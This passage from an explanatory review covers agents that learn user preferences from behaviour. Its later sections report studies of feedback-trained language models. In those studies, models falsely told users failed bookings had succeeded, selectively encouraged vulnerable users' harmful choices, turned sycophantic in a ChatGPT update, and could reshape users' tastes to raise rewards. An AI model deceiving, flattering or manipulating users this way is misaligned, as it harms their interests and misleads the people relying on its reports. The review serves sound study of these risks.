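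The program learns what a user likes without asking him to rate anything. When he accepts a restaurant, the program raises its estimates of how much he likes that restaurant, how much he cares about the attributes he specified, and how much he likes the values he gave, such as "Indian" or "cheap". When he rejects one, the program counts the rejection only against that restaurant, because he had asked for some of its characteristics himself. It uses these estimates to decide what to ask and which restaurants to suggest.

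Twenty-four local people each had around 15 conversations with the program, generally to decide where they would actually eat. The program learned from 13 of the people but not from the other 11, and nobody knew which group they were in.

| Average per conversation | With learning, start to end | Without learning, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with the program | 8.7 to 5.5 | 7.6 to 10.3 |
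| Seconds | 181 to 96 | 132 to 152 |

The trends differed significantly between the groups for exchanges (p = 0.017) and for time (p = 0.011). Practice can't explain the improvement, because the control group had just as much practice and got slower. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people in the control group became less satisfied with the suggestions and explored more alternatives.

The near-halving of conversation time somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the learning group started out slower. At the end, its conversations were 56 seconds shorter than the control group's, a saving of just over a third. Thompson and colleagues also didn't control for how hard each person's restaurant was to find. The saving would probably be smaller today. The speech recogniser rejected 28% of what people said and made them repeat it, so skipping a question saved more time than it would with a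 better recogniser.

Langley defines an adaptive interface as software that reduces users' effort by building a model of them from past interactions. The Place Advisor meets that definition, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they liked it on the questionnaire, how often the first suggestion was acceptable (p = 0.14), or how often the program asked about something the user didn't care about (p = 0.52). With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Each participant also used only one version, whereas the drivers in the simulator tried both.

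### Six years of testing PTIME

The calendar assistant PTIME shows how hard it can be to tell whether learning has helped. It was part of CALO, a large American project to build a learning office assistant, which later led to Siri. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) reports that PTIME typically showed about ten candidate schedules and learned from the one the user picked.

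*Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2017) describes how an independent evaluator compared CALO each year with a version that had its learning removed. People used CALO for a week in a dedicated location instead of their normal offices. The evaluator chose from about 60 question templates on time management, using nine in the second year of the project and adding two in the third. Each template produced three questions, such as how to rank five possible times for a particular meeting. Both versions answered the questions and received scores from 0 to 4.

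The scoring could flatter the version without learning. For ranking questions, the score was

score = 2 × (τ + 1)

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the ranking matches the correct one and −1 if it is the exact reverse. A random ranking has an average τ of 0, so it scores 2 out of 4.

Multiple-choice questions had a similar problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each equally likely to be correct, and a program always answers A. Over three versions of the question, it has a 3/8 chance of getting exactly two right and scoring 2.67, which was above the target for the version that learned. It also has a 1/8 chance of getting all three right, so it would score 2.67 or higher half the time without having learned anything.

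Some correct answers were also a matter of judgement. For the ranking question, an arbitrator looked at everyone's calendars and preferences and decided which times were best. The learner could also only show what it had learned if the rest of CALO worked. At times, other components used so much memory that the whole system slowed down, which made it harder to collect the data PTIME needed.

In retrospect, the developers thought they had paid too little attention to whether the assistant was useful and easy to use. Yorke-Smith lists six lessons, several of which concern the gap between laboratory tests and real use. Testing a whole system can give a misleading impression of one component, and testing one component can give a misleading impression of the whole. Some influences on behaviour exist only in people's normal work, so researchers have to test there, which requires a much more finished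 product. People must also be willing to adopt the system. Office workers can go back to their old calendar if the new one is slow, unlike drivers in a simulator, who will use whatever controller the researchers give them.

### Learned against stated preferences

No study seems to have had the same people use both an agent that follows their stated preferences and one that learns from their reactions, then measured which served them better. PTIME comes closest, because it collected both kinds of preference. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) describes a version in which new users sorted seven criteria by importance, including the meeting's length, who can attend and whether it overlaps with something else.

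The program turned their answers into 28 numbers, one for each criterion and one for each of the 21 pairs. The pairs matter because criteria can interact. For example, someone may accept a shorter meeting or a missing colleague, but not both. PTIME separately learned the same 28 numbers from the schedules the user picked, then combined the two:

value of a schedule = α × value from stated preferences + (1 − α) × value from learned preferences

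The weight α on the user's stated preferences falls as the user makes more choices. Suppose a schedule has a value of 6 under the stated preferences and 2 under the learned ones. Its combined value is 5.2 when α is 0.8 and 2.8 when α has fallen to 0.2.

The stated preferences correlated only weakly with what the researchers took to be people's true preferences, and the study couldn't show that the stated preferences worked better than random numbers. The learning converged on people's true preferences in artificial tests, but the study couldn't show that it did so in practice. The study had few participants and too little data, and the researchers had no sure way to find out anyone's true preferences, so these results don't settle much about either approach.

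People were satisfied with PTIME anyway. An acceptable schedule was usually among the first three on the list, and Berry and colleagues suspect that users may have picked the first acceptable one. If so, their choices were weak evidence of which schedule they liked best, and we can't tell from their satisfaction whether the model was good. When most of the options are acceptable, learning can't help users much.

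Other projects have collected more than one kind of evidence from the same people. *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Policies in a Mobile Social Networking Application* describes PeopleFinder, which shares users' locations with friends, family and colleagues. Users write rules about sharing and can check what the program has disclosed. Machine learning then uses their feedback to refine the rules they stated, not to replace them.

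*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* compares the automated driving styles people choose through an interface with how they drive themselves. But a person's own driving may be the wrong standard, because the four studies that Schwager and colleagues cite disagree about what drivers prefer. Two found that drivers prefer a car that drives like them, and two found that all drivers prefer a more defensive one.

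Schwager's simulator would suit a comparison between a car that learns from drivers' corrections and one that follows settings they choose from a menu. Participants could first make a few drives with the standard controller to provide corrections, then fill in a short menu about how fast they like to take curves and how early to brake for a lower speed limit. They would then try both cars, in random order, on the familiar road and on a new one. The menu-based car should do better on the new road, where the adaptive car has learned nothing. On the familiar road, the adaptive car might well do better, because drivers' corrections cluster in particular bends, and few people would think to list those in a menu.

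## How can an agent learn the wrong thing from ordinary use?

A user's behaviour may not reflect what they want, or it may fit several accounts of what they want equally well. An agent may also get better reactions by influencing the user instead of doing the task better, and its actions may change what the user wants.

### When people do what they would rather not

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. His host might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

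Their model splits a person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as the person's real ones. Suppose a talking news agent plays one story after another. If a story hooks system 1, the listener goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. The model has four quantities:

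  - v is the average value of a story to system 2 while it is still interested.
  - W is the value of whatever else the listener could do in that time.
  - q is the probability, after each story, that system 2 wants more.
  - p is the probability that a story hooks system 1.

System 2 stays interested for 1 ÷ (1 − q) stories on average. System 1 then keeps the listener there for another p ÷ (1 − p) stories, which are worth nothing to him. So

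average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 never opens the program. Here are some made-up cases with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Stories | q | p | Stories heard | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to switch off | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
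| Slightly harder still | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that learns from listening time can't distinguish the second and third cases, because listening time roughly doubles in both, though only one is good for the listener. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the agent can change only p, the setting that maximises listening time leaves the user with a net value of zero. The user quits just past that point, after a period in which every measurement looked encouraging.

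Appealing to system 1 isn't always harmful, because a gripping story may also be a better one. If v rises along with p, listening time and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model describes what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The researchers cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. This fits the model but has other possible explanations.

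In the model, only system 2 decides whether to open the program, so whether a listener comes back is a better sign of value than how long he stays, although it shows only that the value is above zero. An agent could also occasionally ask him which sessions he was glad he had. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts of extra data like this can help a platform work out what kind of content it is serving.

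### The foresight needed to steer an algorithm

A user who knows about the problem could try to fix it himself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worthwhile. For example, a man might want calm music while he works but also love a singer who distracts him. His system 2 decides whether he plays what the program offers, and his system 1 decides how long he listens. The program maximises listening time, so it offers the singer's songs. To get calm music, he has to decline her songs, giving up some enjoyment now.

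The sacrifice pays off only if he looks far enough ahead. If his discount factor is γ, his effective horizon is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), roughly the number of recommendations he takes into account. When enough other listeners want the singer, he will turn her down only if

effective horizon > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of singer)

With values of 10 and 8, the listener has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead, and with 10 and 9, more than 10. A listener who looks less far ahead plays whatever the program offers, and the program in effect trains him.

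Now add a small button that says "not interested". Pressing it does nothing for him directly and costs him a little effort, c. Let k be the time he would spend on calm music divided by the time he would spend on the singer. The required horizon becomes

(value of calm music − k × value of singer + c) ÷ (value of calm music − value of singer)

If c is 1 and he would listen to the singer for twice as long, this is (10 − 4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5 instead of 5. The button helps because he can press it and still play the singer about half the time, so he loses 5 points instead of 8 by sending the message.

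This is a mathematical result about listeners who know exactly what they value, and nobody in the study used a real music player. But it shows a weakness of purely noninvasive interfaces. If users can communicate with the program only by consuming or refusing what it offers, they have to give something up to communicate their preferences. An extra button is slightly more invasive but may burden them less.

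### Telling values from mistakes

Treating system 2 as the real person is an assumption that no amount of watching the listener could confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a *planner*, which contains all his biases and turns those wants into behaviour, which is all the agent sees.

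Take a passenger who says "Slow down!" whenever the limousine gets within 4 seconds of another car. Each of these pairs predicts exactly what he does:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What the car should do for him |
|---|---|---|
| Long gaps | Sensibly | Keep its distance |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever he wants | Anything |
| To make exactly the remarks he makes | By taking the best immediate reward | Leave him occasions to make them |
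| Short gaps | By always picking what he likes least | Drive close behind |

The data provide no evidence against the last row, even though it sounds silly. In the logistic model, reversing the signs of both β and the weights leaves every probability the same, so the data can't distinguish a careful person with one set of weights from a perverse person with the opposite set. The route planners avoided this ambiguity only because their designers assumed that β was positive.

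More observation doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity still remains. They also cite a theorem showing that, without further assumptions, any policy the agent adopts could lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't solve the agent's problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Given a program for the person's behaviour, the pairs in the second and third rows take only a few more lines. Reversing a sensible pair takes two minus signs. A realistic pair is longer because it has to record the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than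 what they will pay for wine. This last claim is less secure, since they support it with examples and call it a conjecture. The whole result also depends on using a reasonable programming language.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. A designer has to build some of these assumptions into the agent. One early attempt, which they consider promising, starts by assuming that the person is rational apart from random errors, then lets a learned planner depart from that assumption to fit the person's systematic errors.

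*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) assumes instead that people make mistakes at first and improve. Suppose a woman is still finding out which kinds of film she likes, and her enjoyment of each film is scored from 0 to 1. If her average loss from choosing the wrong kind shrinks towards zero, a program can do nearly as well as she does by recommending the kind she chose last. If she loses 10 points in total over 100 evenings, the program loses at most 11.

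But the program can't learn much more from this than which kind of film she likes best. If she gives up westerns early, her choices won't show whether she finds them slightly dull or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the full reward function from such a learner. They could recover it under the stronger assumption that she keeps choosing every kind of film at rates given by the choice formula while her estimates of their value converge to the truth. If she then watches twice as many thrillers as comedies and β is 1, thrillers are worth about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) more to her than comedies.

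These results add the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument calls for, so they don't refute it. They apply to a driver who is getting to know a new town, but they don't help with a mistake that someone never stops making, such as eating the chips.

### Flattery and manipulation

An agent that learns from approval can also raise its score by making the user easier to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users, by repeatedly training a small language model that already had safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

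In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned the trip instead, asking one user whether he was sure about New York in that weather. In another task, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them because they rated it well when it did.

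The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task respond this way. The model learned to recognise these users from background details, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The reward favours this kind of personalisation. The behaviour is also hard to detect, because with so few vulnerable users the model scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

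Fixes worked only partly. Filling up to 75% of the training data with safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice. When another model removed problematic conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking. The simulated users were crude, and the study doesn't establish how many real people would reward harmful answers, but it does show that a small number can be enough for an agent to learn to give them.

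A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to agree with and please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

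OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. User approval could hardly have exposed the problem, since the model had learned to seek approval. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

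In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off at Meta. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a message, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and included its predictions in the chatbot's reward, along with scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts in a live test | Helpfulness score |
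|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Fell slightly |
| 0.3 | +28% | Fell further |

Safety scores also fell. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and too much training for hearts could make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. Inaccurate predictions didn't cause the problem, since the prediction model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual hearts across ten versions of the chatbot.

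Real ratings also suggest that people notice some harms and miss others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied users' ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, make his moral judgements for him or lead him to act against his values received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgement, often with regret. But it was still above average when he seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because he didn't know it was false. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

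Sycophantic answers can also make people want more of them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a study of hypothetical conflicts with other people. Sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of the response by 0.63 points and their intention to return by 0.82, but lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34. An agent that counts return visits as satisfaction would treat this as success, so tracking return visits doesn't correct for flattery, even though it helps with the news agent.

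### How much of the flattery comes from feedback?

Recent studies have found evidence against the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from fixed sets of preferences, though, so the result is weak evidence about a product that keeps training on its users' reactions.

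*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among a model's high-reward answers. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 40% of its drafts. If it agrees in 55% of its top-rated drafts, training will make it more sycophantic, and if it agrees in only 30% of them, training should make it less so. The effect depends on both the raters and the starting model.

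Raters vary in how much they favor agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and agreement was often warranted. For moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, people favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in one collection and the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in another.

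The other finding matters more for an agent that builds a profile of its user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, without any ratings or further training. The profiles described invented people, but the result suggests that an agent may flatter a user simply because his views are in its prompt. A designer could reduce the risk by giving the model only the profile entries that a task needs, which would include a preference for short answers but seldom how the user votes.

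### When the agent changes the user

All of this assumes that the user's preferences don't change. Williams and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, say that people's emotions, beliefs and preferences are malleable. A system trained on people's feedback can exploit this. The danger is greater when the agent adds up its rewards over a longer period.

Suppose a listener rates serious news at 6 and gossip at 4. If the agent plays gossip for 30 days, he acquires a taste for it and rates it at 8 from then on. An agent that maximises the next rating plays the news. An agent that maximises the total over a year plays gossip, because it loses 2 points a day for the first 30 days, gains 2 a day afterwards, and is ahead after day 60. The year has gone badly by the listener's original preferences but well by his new ones, and the agent can't tell from his ratings which preferences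 should count.

Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the models noticeably more harmful. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such training improves. They also doubt, citing Carroll and colleagues, that any known remedy is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that agents should model their influence openly. In their framework, the situation has two parts: e, the state of the task, and p, the user's state of mind, such as his trust and expectations. The agent can't observe p directly and estimates it from cues. Its actions change both parts, and it receives two rewards:

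reward = ⟨task reward(e, action), satisfaction reward(e, p, action)⟩

A robot might therefore slow down to rebuild a user's trust, even if it then does the task less well. But because its actions change p, it can also raise its reward by manipulating the user. Tsoi and colleagues call this *influential inseparability*, meaning that an agent able to influence someone for good can also influence them for ill. They argue that an agent influences its user whether or not its designers model that influence, and that designers can limit only what they have modelled. They suggest capping how fast an agent may change a user's trust and adding a reward term that protects the user's autonomy.

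These proposals are untested. In a preliminary study, students were instructed to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, and observers' ratings of its competence correlated with those instructions at 0.69. This shows that an agent's behaviour affects people's opinions of it, but not that an agent can change what people want or that a cap would prevent it. A cap on the speed of change would also allow slow changes, such as the taste for gossip, which took a month to develop.

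Rewarding the agent directly for the user's satisfaction seems the riskiest part of the framework, given what Williams and colleagues found about such rewards. A safer design might estimate the user's state of mind to avoid confusing or alarming him, but leave that estimate out of the reward.

### Lessons the user doesn't know he is giving

Noninvasive collection adds another risk, because the user may not know that the agent is learning. A man whose niece is visiting plays children's songs all Saturday. If he knows that the music player is learning from his choices, he can pause the learning for the day, tell the player that the songs were for her, or decide that he doesn't want it to keep a record of his household at all. If he doesn't know, he can't do any of this, and the player uses his choices for a purpose he didn't agree to.

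The data also gets worse when users don't understand how the agent works. In Shirali's model, a listener can steer the program only if he knows that his refusals affect later recommendations. Schwager's drivers knew that their cars adapted in some way, but they still disliked speeds that the display didn't explain.

Users behave differently when they know how an agent learns from their actions. Suppose a driver knows that the adaptive car averages its own speed of 60 km/h with the speed he reaches. If he wants 70, he can push the car to 80 to bring the average to 70. This does him no harm unless the designers also try to correct for exaggeration. A more serious problem is that people may stop acting naturally if they feel studied. But users can't properly consent to an interface that depends on their not knowing how it uses their actions.

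Microsoft's guidelines for AI interfaces include learning from users' actions over time and letting users give feedback during regular use. They also include immediately updating the system or conveying how an action will affect its future behaviour. An interface that follows only the guideline on learning from actions produces the silent learning described above. The guidelines don't estimate how much effort these features take, so the figures below are made up.

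### Profiles, confirmation and undo

A visible profile lists what the agent has learned and lets the user change it. At 5 seconds an entry, checking 40 entries takes over three minutes, which few people will do often. If the agent showed only new entries, perhaps after each trip, checking them would take a few seconds. Profiles work only if the agent stores something readable, such as named weights or CIPHER's descriptions. A profile also can't protect a user from flattery if he likes its description of him.

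Confirmation means asking before a habit becomes a rule, for example "Should I always decline sales calls?" This would prevent the over-general memories that some assistants store. By the earlier ask-or-act test, asking is worthwhile if a wrong rule could go unnoticed for long. Suppose the rule has a 20% chance of being wrong and, if wrong, would waste 2 minutes a week for ten weeks before the user noticed. Going ahead without asking would waste 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes on average, so a half-minute question is worth it. Confirmation helps less with the potato-chip problem if the agent asks while the user is acting on impulse (system 1). The agent should ask the listener whether he wants more gossip before he opens the program, not in the middle of a story.

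Undo takes the least effort, since the user does nothing until something goes wrong. He still has to notice the fault and find the lesson behind it, so the agent should say which of his actions led to a change. Reversing the lesson can also be hard. A designer can subtract the step that a perceptron took after an old correction, but the weights determine which later choices count as mistakes, so subtracting that step doesn't produce the weights the agent would have had without it. To get those, the agent has to keep a log of the user's choices and replay all of them except the deleted one. This is quick for a route planner with four weights, but it requires storing the user's history, which he may object to more than the lesson itself.

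When a model is trained on everyone's pooled feedback, a single user usually can't undo what it learned. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update by returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours and changed the model for everyone, including people who had liked the update.
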